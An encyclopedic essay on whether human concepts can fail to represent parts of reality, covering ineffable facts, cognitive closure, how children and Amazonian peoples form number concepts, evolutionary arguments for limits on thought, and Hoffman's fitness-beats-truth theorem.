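# Whether human concepts can be too limited to represent parts of the world

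## What it means for a fact to lie beyond a mind's concepts

Human beings think about the world with concepts, such as the concept of a dog or an electron. Philosophers and some scientists disagree about whether the concepts humans have or could form are enough to represent everything there is. The philosopher Thomas Hofweber (2016), in *Intellectual Humility and the Limits of Conceptual Representation*, introduces the problem with the example of a squirrel. Social media are central to present-day marketing, and people can easily state this fact, but the squirrel cannot think it. More evidence would not help, because the squirrel lacks the concepts it would need even to wonder whether the thought is true.

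Some writers think there must be facts that lie beyond human concepts, as this one lies beyond the squirrel's. Others reply that language and instruments let humans represent anything, or that the idea of a fact no human could think is incoherent. Much of the disagreement depends on what "cannot represent" means.

### What a concept is

*Concepts* (Shea 2024) defines a concept as a mental representation that refers to things in the world and can recombine with others to make up deliberate thoughts. A person who thinks that birds fly uses the concepts of birds and flying, and can reuse the concept of birds to think that birds have feathers. Many theorists treat this freedom to recombine as essential, following the philosopher Gareth Evans's generality constraint. Under this constraint, someone who can combine the concepts of Anji, Bryce and loving to think that Anji loves Bryce can also think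 that Bryce loves Anji. The conceptual repertoire of a kind of mind is all the concepts it has or could form by its own means.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) describes two rivals to the view that concepts are mental representations. On one, concepts are abilities, such as the ability to tell cats from other things and to draw inferences about them. On the other, they are abstract objects, roughly the meanings of words. Christopher Peacocke, who defends a view of the second kind, objected that if concepts were mental representations, it would make no sense to say that there are concepts humans will never acquire, because no one's mind would contain the relevant representations. Defenders of mental representations answer that a concept is a type, as the word "chair" is a type whose instances are utterances, and that a type can lack instances in any human mind.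 This answer seems to work, and if it does, the mental-representation view, which is the default in cognitive science, allows for concepts that humans never acquire.

Minds and machines also represent things without concepts. A photograph of a street can be accurate or inaccurate, but unlike the thought that the street is empty, it can't be true or false. Sensation is a less obvious case. Shea points out that English speakers can hear the difference between the sounds /r/ and /l/ without having any representation of /r/ that they could use in deliberate thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonconceptual Mental Content* describes a family of theories on which a mental state can represent the world even if whoever has it lacks the concepts needed to specify what it represents. For example, someone might see two shades of red as different without having a separate concept for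 each.

A fact might show up in a picture or in someone's experience and still be one that the person cannot think. In *Are There Ineffable Aspects of Reality?*, Hofweber imagines photographing something that no human could describe. The photograph would not settle whether humans can have a conceptual representation of every fact, the kind found in thought and language.

### Four ways to fall short

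Nobody will ever find out whether the number of *Tyrannosaurus rex* that ever lived was odd or even, because too little evidence survives. Yet both answers are easy to state, and one of them is true. Hofweber distinguishes representing a fact from having good reason to think the representation correct, and treats both as necessary for knowledge. Humans can represent the fact about the dinosaurs, but they cannot have good reason to think that representation correct.

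A fact can also be beyond us because we lack the time or memory to represent it, even though we have the concepts. One example is the distance between every grain of sand on Earth and every other grain. With some 10^24 grains, there are about 5 × 10^47 distances, and no one could live long enough to say or think them all. But the whole fact is only a very long conjunction of ordinary statements about two grains, so someone with unlimited time and memory could state it. Hofweber calls a fact of this sort de facto ineffable.

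People also say that they cannot understand a theory when they mean that it makes no sense to them. Quantum superposition, in which a particle can be at two locations at the same time, strikes almost everyone this way, yet physicists can write down the equations and describe the behaviour of particles accurately. Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, use cases like this to distinguish two senses of "understanding". Representational access is the ability to produce a true description or theory of something, while intuitive grasp is the psychological sense of having understood a theory. Each can occur without the other. Ptolemy's Earth-centred astronomy is easy enough to grasp but false. Superposition may be impossible to grasp, but if quantum mechanics is broadly right, humans have representational access to it anyway. Whether people feel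 they understand something is therefore poor evidence of whether it lies beyond human thought.

The squirrel's trouble with marketing differs from these cases because the squirrel cannot represent the fact at all. An ineffable fact, in Hofweber's sense, is one that human beings cannot in principle represent in thought or language, even with unlimited time and memory. Every ineffable fact is unknowable, since knowing a fact requires representing it, but the dinosaur case shows that a fact can be unknowable without being ineffable. Nobody can give an example of an ineffable fact, because completing the sentence "the fact that … is ineffable" would state the fact. This is awkward but not contradictory, because people can say true things about a fact they cannot state, including that they cannot state it.

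The definition is narrower than everyday talk of the ineffable. Someone who says "I can't tell you how happy I am" could say "extremely happy", though the words wouldn't make the listener feel it. A mystic's claimed insight that no language can convey doesn't count either, because the mystic has still had the thought. Hofweber also sets aside cases like the fact that I am hungry now, which he treats as the same fact as the fact that a certain person is hungry at a certain time. If the two were different, only I could state the first, and only now, so there would be countless ineffable facts that revealed nothing about the limits of human minds.

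### Cognitive closure

An earlier definition starts from the mind rather than the fact. The philosopher Colin McGinn introduced the term "cognitive closure" in his 1989 paper *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* A type of mind is cognitively closed to a property or theory if none of its procedures for forming concepts can lead it to grasp the property or understand the theory.

Perceptual closure, the corresponding limit on the senses, is a kind of mind's inability to perceive a property without instruments. Human eyes, for instance, cannot see most of the electromagnetic spectrum. People still have a concept of radio waves, so perceptual closure need not bring cognitive closure. Perceptual closure would bring cognitive closure in a mind whose every idea had to copy something it had perceived. McGinn calls this a Humean mind, after David Hume, who thought human minds worked that way. Such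 a mind could never form the concept of an atom, though it might notice that something about matter needed explaining.

A property can be real even if some mind is closed to it. The invisible parts of the spectrum are as real as the visible part, and electrons exist although, presumably, no monkey can conceive of one. McGinn concludes that nothing in the concept of reality guarantees that everything real is open to human concepts. He states that this conclusion depends on realism, the view that what exists does not depend on what minds can conceive. The conclusion also establishes only that human concepts could be limited in this way. The monkeys' limitation is not, by itself, a reason to think that humans are closed to anything in particular.

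McGinn calls a problem relatively closed if some kinds of mind could solve it and others could not. Elementary arithmetic problems are an example, since humans can solve them but armadillos cannot. A problem is absolutely closed if no possible mind could solve it. Claims about human limits require only relative closure. Hofweber's definition of the ineffable is also relative, because it concerns what humans can represent, regardless of what gods or aliens might be able to represent.

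Vlerick and Boudry spell out conditions for cognitive closure that McGinn left implicit. The obstacle must lie in the mind itself. What lies beyond the edge of the visible universe doesn't qualify, because even a far more intelligent creature on Earth could not observe it. The obstacle must also hold in principle and be complete, so that this kind of mind cannot reach a true theory of the property by any route. McGinn claims that humans cannot explain how the brain produces consciousness, but Vlerick and Boudry argue that his case falls short of this standard because it shows at most that humans could not grasp the true explanation intuitively.

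### Where representation can fail, and a test

The sentence "grass is green" represents an object as having a property. Hofweber uses sentences of this form to distinguish three ways a thinker might be unable to represent a fact. The thinker might be unable to represent the object or the property, or the fact might require a representation with a structure that the thinker does not have.

Hofweber proposes the "incommunicability test" to find out which of these failures would be a limit in principle. If a being that could represent the fact and had also mastered a human language still could not tell people the fact, however hard it tried, then the fact is beyond them because of the kind of mind they have.

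One case is a missing object, such as a planet so remote that no light or other influence from it has ever reached the Earth. On some theories, thinking about a particular object requires a causal connection with it, so nobody here can think about that planet in particular. An alien who can refer to the planet could make this possible by telling us its name, much as we can refer to Socrates because earlier speakers could. Humans lacked only contact with the planet, which a human closer to it would have had.

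A mind can be in contact with a thing without having the right concept of it. McGinn, in *Cognitive Closure De Dicto and De Re*, gives the example of an ape that can think about the sun but lacks the concept of the centre of the solar system. The ape lacks a property to ascribe to the sun, and the test gives a less clear result in this case.

Suppose the alien offers a new predicate, such as Hofweber's invented "is wallereanesfsa". A person could then truly say that a certain rock is wallereanesfsa. Hofweber thinks this might be enough to represent the fact, even if the speaker does not understand what the sentence represents. McGinn's definition requires more. He holds that humans cannot form a concept of what echolocation is like for a bat, although they can refer to the bat's experience. If a talking bat gave people a word for that experience, they could truly repeat that bats have it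 every night, but they would have no better idea what it is like. They would meet, or nearly meet, Hofweber's standard but remain cognitively closed in McGinn's sense. Hofweber finds it unclear whether McGinn means a limit on what humans can represent or on what they can understand.

Letting the alien supply names may also make too much expressible, because if it can name objects and properties, it can perhaps name facts too. It could call one of its own truths "Fred", and any English speaker could then say "Fred is true", which holds exactly when the alien's truth does. Pruss (2025), in *The unthinkable and the ineffable*, gives a version without an alien. If Alice is thinking about exactly one fact, we can stipulate that "Xyzzies" is a sentence whose content is that fact. Pruss adds that this does not make every fact expressible. There might be a fact that a person can think about only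 together with others, and then there may be no way to single it out and give it a sentence.

Hofweber closes the loophole by stipulation. His test lets people have names for any objects they like, except for things such as facts and propositions that already have the content of a whole sentence. He leaves open whether it should allow the same for properties. The stipulation is reasonable because worries about the limits of the human mind are not about a shortage of labels, and without this rule every truth would count as expressible merely because someone could label it.

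Under this rule, a fact can still lie beyond a mind's concepts if the mind's thoughts lack the structure needed to express it. For example, "The street is wet because it rained" joins two whole sentences with a connective, but a mind might only be able to think thoughts that ascribe one property to one object. A human could tell this mind that the street is wet, and give it names for all the objects and properties it lacked, but it still couldn't form a thought with "because". It might try to treat the two facts as objects and ascribe something to them, but the rule against naming facts forbids that.

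Humans do have "because", but other facts may need structures that human thought lacks, as this imaginary mind lacks connectives. In *Why Our Natural Languages Are Ideal Languages for Metaphysics*, Hofweber (2021) calls such facts structurally ineffable. He contrasts them with content-ineffable facts, for which humans have the right form of representation and lack only the object or property to fill it. The alien could supply that object or property, but it could supply a missing form only if human minds were able to learn it, and in that case the fact would not have been ineffable in the first place. Hofweber argues in the same work that no fact is structurally ineffable, and Filcheva, in *The Ineffable and Its Many Manifestations*, argues that the idea is incoherent.

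### Earlier versions of the question

The idea that human faculties limit human knowledge is much older than these definitions. John Locke, in *Of the Extent of Human Knowledge*, a chapter of the *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* of 1690, held that "we can have knowledge no further than we have ideas". On McGinn's reading, Locke concluded that the true science of matter would stay out of reach for ever, because perception tightly constrains human ideas of matter. Physics has since gone much further than that. Immanuel Kant argued in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781) that humans know things only as they appear in space and time, which are forms of human perception, and never as they are in themselves. Kant did allow that people can think of things in themselves, so the limit applies more to knowledge than to thought. In 1872 the physiologist Emil du Bois-Reymond told a congress of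 German scientists that the ultimate nature of matter and the enigma of consciousness lay beyond science, and closed with the words "ignoramus" (we do not know) and "ignorabimus" (we will not know). The mathematician David Hilbert replied in 1930 that "we must know – we will know". Humans are in a better position than the squirrel, since du Bois-Reymond could at least state the questions he declared unanswerable, but the answers might still require concepts that no human can form. McGinn made this stronger kind of claim about consciousness more than a century after du Bois-Reymond's speech.

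## How humans form concepts from perception and go past it

On McGinn's definition, what a mind is closed to depends on how it forms concepts. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about how humans form concepts, and each account implies different limits on human thought.

### Concepts as copies of perceptions

David Hume's account sets the narrowest limits. His copy principle holds that every simple idea copies an impression, something a person has sensed or felt, and that all other ideas combine these copies. A person who has seen gold and mountains can think of a golden mountain, but not of a thing whose elements they have never experienced. This is why McGinn's imaginary Humean mind could never think of atoms. Hume accepted similar consequences for humans. People see one billiard ball hit another and the second ball move, but they never see anything that forces it to move. As McGinn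 reads him, Hume argued in effect that no human could grasp a theory that relies on objective causal necessity.

Humans do think about atoms, so their minds are not Humean. Everyday concepts are also a problem for the copy principle. The psychologist Susan Carey points out in *Précis of The Origin of Concepts* (2011) that nobody can express the meanings of words like "cause", "seven", "gold" or even "dog" in terms of perceptual features.

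Lawrence Barsalou's theory of perceptual symbols also ties concepts closely to the senses. On this theory, thinking about a hammer involves partly re-running the brain activity that goes with seeing one and swinging it. On the strong version, a concept is nothing more than such a simulation, which would put the limits of thought close to where Hume put them. But Shea reports evidence against the strong version. Some patients lack the motor abilities and motor brain activity that normally go with the concept of a hammer, yet they can still name a picture of one and say what it is for. A weaker version, on which concepts usually give access to sensory information, fits the evidence better and implies no particular limit on thought.

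### What people born blind know about colour

Locke thought that a person born blind could learn to call marigolds "yellow" but might take the word to describe their texture. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, tested what people born blind know about how animals look by comparing 20 blind adults with 20 sighted adults. In one task, participants sorted cards naming 30 animals into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour. The researchers then correlated how often each group put each pair of animals in the same pile. The correlation was 0.81 for shape and 0.77 for texture, but only 0.35 for colour. Sighted people put polar bears, sheep and swans together as white animals, while blind people formed no such groups.

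Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is, rather than remembering how sighted people describe it. For instance, blind participants judged that bats have the skin of a mammal and the shape of a bird. If they had relied on remembered descriptions, they should have done best on colour, where sighted participants agreed most on the words to use, but they did worst on it. Inference works fairly well for shape and texture but fails for colour, because the sighted group's colour piles had almost no correlation (0.03) with how closely related the animals were.

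People born blind may know few facts about particular colours and still understand what colour is. *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Aheimer and colleagues, 2021) found that 20 blind adults were less likely than sighted ones to know that bananas are yellow, but that both groups reasoned in the same way about which things have consistent colours. Both thought two bananas were more likely than two cars to have the same colour, and they drew similar conclusions about made-up objects. Experience does seem to add something, since *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering and colleagues, 2018) found that people blind from an early age judge red to be heavier than yellow, as sighted people do, but less strongly.

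McGinn says that a man born blind cannot grasp the concept of a visual experience of red. None of these studies contradicts him, because they tested what people know about colour as a property of objects, not whether they know what seeing it is like. They do show that being unable to perceive colour need not prevent someone from forming concepts of it.

### Concepts as ways of keeping track

The philosopher Ruth Millikan's theory helps to explain how someone could have a concept of a property they cannot perceive. She ties having a concept to the ability to recognise the same thing on different occasions. People may recognise a dog by its looks or bark, or because someone mentions it. In Shea's summary of the theory, the concept refers to dogs because learning or natural selection has preserved a pattern of behaviour that works when the thinker acts on dogs. People can therefore think about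 a thing even when they are badly wrong about it, like someone who believes arthritis occurs in muscles. They can also fail to notice that they have met the same thing twice. Babylonian astronomers had separate concepts for the morning star and the evening star, although both were Venus.

If this is right, a mind can think about whatever it can keep track of, even through other people's reports, so a blind person can think about red by relying on people who see it. Humans still could not think about something that made no difference to anything they could respond to, but this limit would allow many more concepts than Hume's.

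### What infants start with

Keeping track of a thing requires some grasp of what counts as the same thing, and infants seem to have this very early. Elizabeth Spelke and Katherine Kinzler found that assumptions about objects and agents guide how babies track things in their first year. Carey calls the systems responsible "core cognition" and describes three, for objects, agents and numbers. She argues that the mechanisms that pick out these things are innate, meaning they are not learned.

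Much of her evidence comes from infants aged two months or more, who have had some time to learn. But she argues that if they were learning from the regularities they see, they should learn different things at different times. By two months, a baby has seen objects disappear behind other objects thousands of times, but has probably never seen anyone put a rod into a cylinder. Yet infants begin to expect solid objects to behave as they really do in both situations at about the same age. Newly hatched chicks also represent objects, so such a mechanism can at least evolve.

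Researchers disagree about whether these early representations are concepts. Carey thinks they are, partly because infants use them to make decisions. Babies who watch someone put crackers into two buckets can use what they remember to choose which bucket to crawl to. She also argues that no description of shapes, colours and paths of motion could capture what it is to be an agent with a goal.

Humans would then start life with more than Hume allowed, but with concepts suited to middle-sized objects, other agents and small or approximate numbers. The core systems last for life, and adults show the same limits as infants when they can't rely on anything else. But people can build explicit theories that overturn some of the assumptions in these systems, so core cognition doesn't set the limits of human thought.

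### From visible things to invisible ones

One way people form concepts of things they can't perceive is by analogical extension. McGinn gives the concept of a molecule as an example. Someone starts with the idea of a visible object, such as a grain of sand, and thinks of something of the same general kind but much smaller. This works only for things that resemble what people perceive, and that restriction matters to McGinn's argument about consciousness.

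Scientists can also name something by the part it plays in a theory, without a model of what it is like. Johannes Kepler thought that the sun must somehow be making the planets move, and he coined the term *vis motrix* for whatever it emitted that moved them. At first the term was what Carey calls a placeholder, with little meaning beyond its connections to other terms. Kepler filled in the details over several years by comparing the force with light and magnetism. Newton's concept of gravity developed from this one, but in his theory gravity explains why planets depart from motion at constant velocity, not why they move at all.

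Children go through something similar when they learn about density. Many start with a single notion of heaviness that does not distinguish weight from density, and they confidently say that a small piece of Styrofoam weighs nothing. To them, the formula "density equals weight divided by volume" means little more than that something equals something else divided by something. Carey describes a curriculum by the psychologist Carol Smith that helps pupils give these terms meaning. Pupils consider how a grain of rice could weigh nothing if fifty grains have a measurable weight. They also work with drawings of dots spread evenly over boxes, in which the dots stand for weight, the boxes for volume, and the number of dots per box for density.

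A concept that gets its meaning from a theory need not resemble anything people can perceive, so this method can take them much further beyond perception than analogy alone can. But they have to be able to state how the new term relates to others.

### How a child gets from small sets to counting

Carey uses the term "Quinian bootstrapping", after the philosopher W. V. Quine, for the process that gives placeholders their meaning. Her most detailed example is how children learn the counting numbers. Infants have one system that keeps a separate symbol in memory for each object, up to three or four. Another system represents larger quantities approximately, and whether it can distinguish two quantities depends on their ratio, so it can't distinguish 10 from 11. Language adds distinctions such as singular and plural, but none of these resources can represent exactly seven.

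American middle-class children learn to recite the number words soon after their second birthday, but take another year and a half or two years to learn what counting is for. At first, "one, two, three, four" means no more to them than "a, b, c, d". Then they learn what "one" means, and treat all the other number words as meaning roughly "some". Seven to nine months later they learn "two", and after that "three" and "four". At each stage they perform consistently across very different tasks. A child who knows only "one" and "two" cannot hand over three objects on request, and fails other tests that involve "three".

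Carey suggests that the child stores a model in memory of a set with one member, and applies "one" to any set that matches it one-to-one. Models with two, three and four members give "two", "three" and "four" their meanings in the same way. The child then notices that these are the first four words of the counting list they have memorised. Each of these words after "one" refers to a set with one more object than the word before, and the child concludes that this holds for the whole list. "Seven" now means one more than six, although the child has no stored model with seven members.

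Lance Rips and colleagues objected that the child's conclusion does not guarantee that the child has learned the natural numbers, because it might also fit a system that eventually loops back to the beginning, like the hours on a clock. Carey (2008) replied in *Math Schemata and the Origins of Number Representations*. She agreed that mathematical concepts get most of their content from their role in thinking, but argued that number words also get content from the child's ability to represent how many things are in actual sets. This ability probably helps rule out a looping list, because adding another block to a pile never returns it to a single block.

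### Can learning add anything new?

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that learning could never give anyone a new basic concept. Suppose someone is learning the made-up word "blick" from examples. They guess that blicks are green and square, and keep the guess if it fits further examples. But to make this guess, they must already have the concepts of green and square. Fodor thought all concept learning worked like this, by forming and testing hypotheses. If so, people can learn only concepts they could already express by combining the ones they have.

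People could still learn a great deal in this way if most concepts were combinations of simpler ones, but attempts to define ordinary concepts have mostly failed. Fodor concluded, at least at one time, that nearly all the concepts expressed by single words are innate. This is hard to believe, since it would make the concept of a carburettor innate, but it is not easy to show where the argument goes wrong. On this view, people have only innate concepts and whatever they can build from them. Fodor also held that evolved minds are bounded.

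Carey agrees that learning broadly consists of testing hypotheses, but denies that the learner must be able to state the hypothesis at the start. A child learns the word "seven" before having the concept, and can then attach a meaning to the word. A defender of Fodor can answer that the child must already be able to think "one more" to work out how the list of number words continues. Carey replies that infants have this information only implicitly. An infant comparing two remembered sets can detect that one has an extra member, but has no symbol for any number. Bootstrapping turns what was implicit in the comparison into something the child can think about. This seems to give the child a new concept, because no combination of the infant's earlier symbols meant seven.

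Another reply, which Shea attributes to Stephen Laurence and Eric Margolis and to Michael Strevens, is that a new mental symbol can get its content from the psychological structure it fits into. For example, children assume that animals of one kind share some hidden property. They say that an animal born a skunk is still a skunk even if it later looks and behaves like a cat. A child who meets a new kind of animal could set up a symbol for it on this assumption. The symbol would then refer to that kind because of how the child uses it, so the child would not need to test a definition.

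In *Why concepts are (probably) vectors*, Piantadosi, Muller and colleagues describe how a system can represent things it has no built-in symbols for. Most computer processors have no built-in fractions, but a program can store the fraction a/b as the pair (a, b). To add two fractions, it turns (a, b) and (c, d) into (ad + cb, bd). The first number in a pair counts as the numerator only because of how the program uses it. Some very simple systems can imitate any computation in this way, and Piantadosi and colleagues suggest that humans have something similar in their heads.

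Fodor could say that such a system had the power to express all these things from the beginning. This is true in a sense, but it makes his conclusion much less restrictive, because a repertoire includes the concepts a mind could form, and a system that can imitate any computation could form a vast range of them from very little. But none of these replies shows that humans can form every concept. Being able to imitate any computation doesn't guarantee that a symbol will refer to the right thing in the world, and a child learning to count needs a list of words that other people have invented.

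### Exact numbers without number words

Researchers can test how much a list of number words matters by studying people whose language has few of them. In 2004 Peter Gordon reported that speakers of Pirahã, a language of the Brazilian Amazon, made mistakes even when they only had to match a row of objects one for one. This suggested that people without number words might have no concept of exact quantity.

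In *Number as a cognitive technology* (2008), Frank, Everett and colleagues repeated the work more systematically. They asked Pirahã speakers to describe different numbers of spools of thread. When the researchers added spools one at a time, speakers used the word *hói* only for a single spool. But when they started with ten and took spools away, some speakers used it for as many as six. *Hói* seems to mean something like "few", and the language apparently has no word for exactly one.

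Fourteen adults then had to put out as many balloons as there were spools. They got 54 of 56 trials right when the spools were in a row in front of them. Gordon's participants may have done worse because he used batteries on an uneven surface, where they could roll. When the researchers hid the spools, or laid them in a line stretching away from the participant, the score fell to 24 of 56. Nine of the adults also tried to match spools dropped one by one into a cup, and got 12 of 36 right. The Pirahã evidently understood that the match had to be exact, but had trouble keeping track of an exact number across time or space. Still, someone can pair balloons with spools without representing how many there are, so success on the first task doesn't show that the Pirahã have a concept of seven. In *Language as a Cognitive Technology*, Frank, Fedorenko and Gibson found that Americans do about as badly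 as the Pirahã when a verbal task stops them from counting.

Having some number words may not be enough either. Pica, Lemer and colleagues (2004), in *Exact and Approximate Arithmetic in an Amazonian Indigene Group*, tested 55 speakers of Mundurukú, which has words only for one to five, and 10 French speakers. The Mundurukú could judge which of two sets of 20 to 80 dots was larger, and even the youngest group was right 70.5% of the time. They were nearly perfect at exact subtraction when the starting number was below four. When it was eight, they chose the correct answer from three options only 49.6% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. The French speakers' performance fell only slightly. Mundurukú speakers also use most of their number words loosely, and used the word for five on only 28% of trials with five dots. Pica and colleagues therefore suggest that the Mundurukú lack a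 counting routine more than they lack names for numbers.

The effects of language are hard to separate from those of schooling and culture when comparing peoples as different as the French and the Mundurukú. Pitt, Gibson and Piantadosi (2022), in *Exact Number Concepts Are Limited to the Verbal Count Range*, avoided part of this problem by comparing 30 adults from one people, the Tsimane' of Bolivia. Half could count only to somewhere between six and 20, and the other half to at least 40. On a matching task, participants switched from exact answers to estimates at or before the highest number they could count to. This is the best evidence here that exact concepts of larger numbers depend on counting, although people who count higher may also have had more practice with quantities. The symbols used for counting need not be words, and Gibson told MIT's news office that fingers might work as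 well.

Other results give less clear support to the idea that counting words matter. *Verbal counting and the timing of number acquisition in an indigenous Amazonian group* (2022) describes a study of Australian children whose languages have no words for high exact numbers. They did as well as English-speaking children on exact number tasks, but used spatial strategies where the English speakers relied on words. In *Numerical cognition in speakers of an Amazonian language with exactly twenty number words*, da Silva Sinha, Kamaiura Sabino and colleagues (2026) found that 12 speakers of Awetý did about as well as 12 Portuguese speakers on exact tasks with numbers up to 20. One would expect this if counting words matter, but the study didn't test larger numbers, where the two groups might have differed.

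Pirahã and Mundurukú speakers' difficulty with larger numbers is not cognitive closure, since people can acquire the missing tools. Most of the Pano languages of Amazonia, for example, traditionally had established words only for one and two. According to *Making up numbers in Pano languages* (2025), their speakers are inventing new expressions for quantities and borrowing Spanish numerals in response to contact with other cultures and growing economic pressure.

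## Why an evolved mind might leave parts of the world out

Pirahã speakers can learn to count if someone teaches them. Some philosophers and scientists think human minds also have gaps that no teaching could fill, and their usual reason is that these minds evolved.

### The argument from natural selection

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Human minds evolved to deal with problems of survival and reproduction in a world of midsize, fairly stable objects.
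2. This history gave them a particular cognitive structure.
3. Any cognitive structure makes some thoughts possible and rules out others.
4. Some facts are therefore probably beyond human thought.

In his version of this argument, Hofweber points out that much of reality is unlike the midsize objects among which our minds evolved. Very small things, for example, behave quite differently, so our minds probably aren't suited to representing everything. But this example also counts against him. Physicists have discovered how very small things behave and can describe it accurately, so evolved minds have already gone well beyond what they evolved for.

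*The end of science?* (Boudry, Vlerick and Edis, 2020) summarises the psychologist Steven Pinker's argument that selection tends to produce quick solutions to immediate problems. If our ancestors could reproduce without understanding the universe, he argues, evolving the brainpower to understand it would have been a waste. This is a good reason to doubt that any human ability evolved for understanding the universe, but an ability can have uses that played no part in its evolution. For example, people can read and play chess, although neither activity existed when human brains evolved.

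Other writers draw the opposite conclusion from the same history. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued that a world in which evolution produces intelligent creatures must be intelligible. Our ancestors did depend on understanding their surroundings, but this supports only the conclusion that we can understand the parts of the world that affected their survival.

### Fodor and Chomsky on built-in structure

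Fodor calls a mind epistemically bounded if its organisation puts "epistemically significant constraints" on the beliefs it can have. Vlerick (2014), in *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure*, takes this to mean constraints that block true, non-trivial beliefs.

Fodor argued that minds are bounded for a reason that doesn't depend on evolution. Anything that learns must have some built-in structure, and he found it hard to see how a theory could describe such a structure without implying that there are beliefs the mind cannot entertain. He concluded that there must be "thoughts that we are unequipped to think", and he dismissed the idea of an unbounded mind as incoherent. If he is right, a mind that engineers designed would be bounded for the same reason. He also held that people can only recombine an innate stock of concepts. If so, nothing guarantees that the stock contains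 the concepts a true science would need.

The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguishes problems from mysteries. A problem is a question that humans could in principle answer, even if nobody has yet. How organisms inherit their traits was a problem before Crick and Watson's work on DNA. A mystery is a question that humans can never answer because of their biology.

Chomsky attributes science to a "science-forming faculty", meaning whatever parts of the mind take part in scientific inquiry. He argues that, like other biological systems, it has both scope and limits, and that both come from the same structure. He compares it to the ability to learn language. Children hear too little speech to work out their language's grammar by generalising from examples, so Chomsky concludes that they are born with a bias towards grammars of a certain kind. This bias lets them learn any human language, but it would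 stop them from learning one with a radically different grammar in the same way. If the science-forming faculty works like this, it makes some theories available to people and puts others out of reach. Alien scientists with a different faculty might find theories that no human could.

Chomsky thinks anyone who accepts modern biology must regard the existence of such limits as a truism. The comparison with language supports a weaker claim, because even if no child could pick up the alien grammar by hearing it, adult linguists might still work out its rules and write them down. Neither Fodor nor Chomsky claims to identify exactly which truths are out of reach, and Chomsky doubts that anyone can draw a sharp line between problems and mysteries.

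### Whether constraints imply closure

Vlerick accepts that human minds have a built-in structure that constrains what people can think, but he rejects Fodor's further premise that a constrained mind must be closed to some aspects of the world. In the numbered argument above, his objection applies to the step from the claim that certain thoughts are ruled out to the claim that certain facts are out of reach.

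Vlerick's main reason is that one thing can have many representations. One creature might represent a point in space with two numbers, one for each axis. Another might divide space into frames, divide each frame into smaller frames, and identify a point by the small frame that contains it. The second creature may be unable to think in coordinates, but it can pick out the same points just as precisely. Vlerick suggests that people who overlook this are treating true thoughts as mirror images, as if each state of the world had only one correct representation. He prefers the philosopher Alvin Goldman's comparison with clothes. Many garments can fit the same body, though whether a garment fits still depends on the body.

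The example works because both creatures can distinguish the same points. Suppose another creature represents only how far each place is from its nest. It cannot distinguish two places at the same distance in opposite directions, however long it thinks, so its system is weaker than coordinates. Vlerick's reply shows that constraints can be harmless, so closure does not follow from constraints alone. But it does not show that the constraints on human thought are harmless, and Vlerick allows that some aspects of the world might be beyond us. He also objects that Fodor and Chomsky judge what humans can understand by what the unaided mind can, when people do science with mathematics, instruments and one another's help.

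The evolutionary argument can still hold despite these objections if it concludes only that humans probably can't represent some facts. Hofweber supports this weaker conclusion with an argument about coincidence. If the facts humans can represent exactly matched all the facts there are, there should be an explanation for the match. The world's influence on our minds could explain why some of our representations are accurate, but not why they would cover everything. Without a better explanation, Hofweber says, we should expect no such match.

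If very few possible minds can represent everything, one shaped by local needs is unlikely to be among them. But perhaps any mind that can combine concepts freely and introduce new terms can represent whatever other minds can. An evolved mind would then not need luck for its concepts to fit the rest of the world. Nobody knows which is true. It is therefore reasonable to guess that human concepts leave some parts of the world out, but we can't infer how much.

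### Perception tuned to payoff

In 1881 Charles Darwin wrote of a "horrid doubt" about whether the convictions of a mind descended from those of lower animals can be trusted, as Vlerick and Boudry recount. Darwin worried that human beliefs might be false, whereas Fodor worried that some true ones might be missing. The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman has applied a mathematical version of Darwin's worry to perception. He argues that selection favours perceptions that track payoff, meaning how much a thing helps the creature survive and reproduce, and that these generally outcompete accurate ones. Vision scientists usually assume instead that more accurate perceptions are more useful, and so that selection favours accuracy.

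Hoffman, Singh and Prakash, in *The interface theory of perception*, compare what we perceive to a computer desktop. Two icons in the same folder may stand for files stored in different places on the disk, and the desktop is useful partly because it hides this. In their theory, objects are like the icons, and space and time are like the desktop. In Edge's *What Scientific Idea Is Ready for Retirement?* (2014), Hoffman writes that space, time, physical objects and causality are "a species-specific adaptation, not an insight".

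A small example shows how less accurate perception can serve a creature better. Suppose patches of land contain salt at levels from 1 to 6, all equally likely. Too little or too much salt is bad for the creature, so the middle levels are best. The creature has only two percepts, and the table shows two ways it might use them.

| Salt level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff | 1 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
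| Percepts that keep the order | low | low | low | high | high | high |
| Percepts tuned to payoff | bad | bad | good | good | bad | bad |

The creature comes across two random patches and chooses the one whose percept has the higher average payoff. If the percepts are "low" and "high", both kinds of patch pay an average of (1 + 3 + 6)/3, or 3.33, so perception doesn't help the creature choose and it earns that average. If the percepts are "good" and "bad", a good patch always pays 6 and a bad one pays 2 on average. The chance that both patches are bad is 2/3 × 2/3, or 4/9. The creature gets a good patch the other 5/9 of the time, so it earns an average of 5/9 × 6 + 4/9 × 2, or 4.22.

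Here, a creature that drew the line between levels 2 and 3 would earn 3.78, more than if it drew the line in the middle, and would still keep the levels in order. But no division that keeps the order does as well as dividing the levels into "good" and "bad".

### The fitness-beats-truth theorem

Prakash, Stephens and colleagues, in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, present a general result. They assume a world with a set of possible states, each with a prior probability and a payoff that is never negative. A fixed rule determines which percept each state produces, or with what probability, and the number of percepts is finite. Two strategies then compete in a very large population. Creatures following either strategy have the same percepts and know the same probabilities and payoffs, but they choose differently:

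- A "Truth" creature works out the most probable state behind each percept on offer. It then chooses the percept whose most probable state has the highest payoff.
- A "Fitness-only" creature averages the payoffs of all the states that could lie behind each percept, weighted by their probabilities. It then chooses the percept with the highest average.

The theorem gives a minimum chance that Fitness-only strictly dominates Truth, and so drives it to extinction, when the payoffs and prior probabilities could be anything. With |X| percepts, this minimum is (|X| − 3)/(|X| − 1), which is 0.5 for five percepts, 0.8 for 11 and 0.98 for 101.

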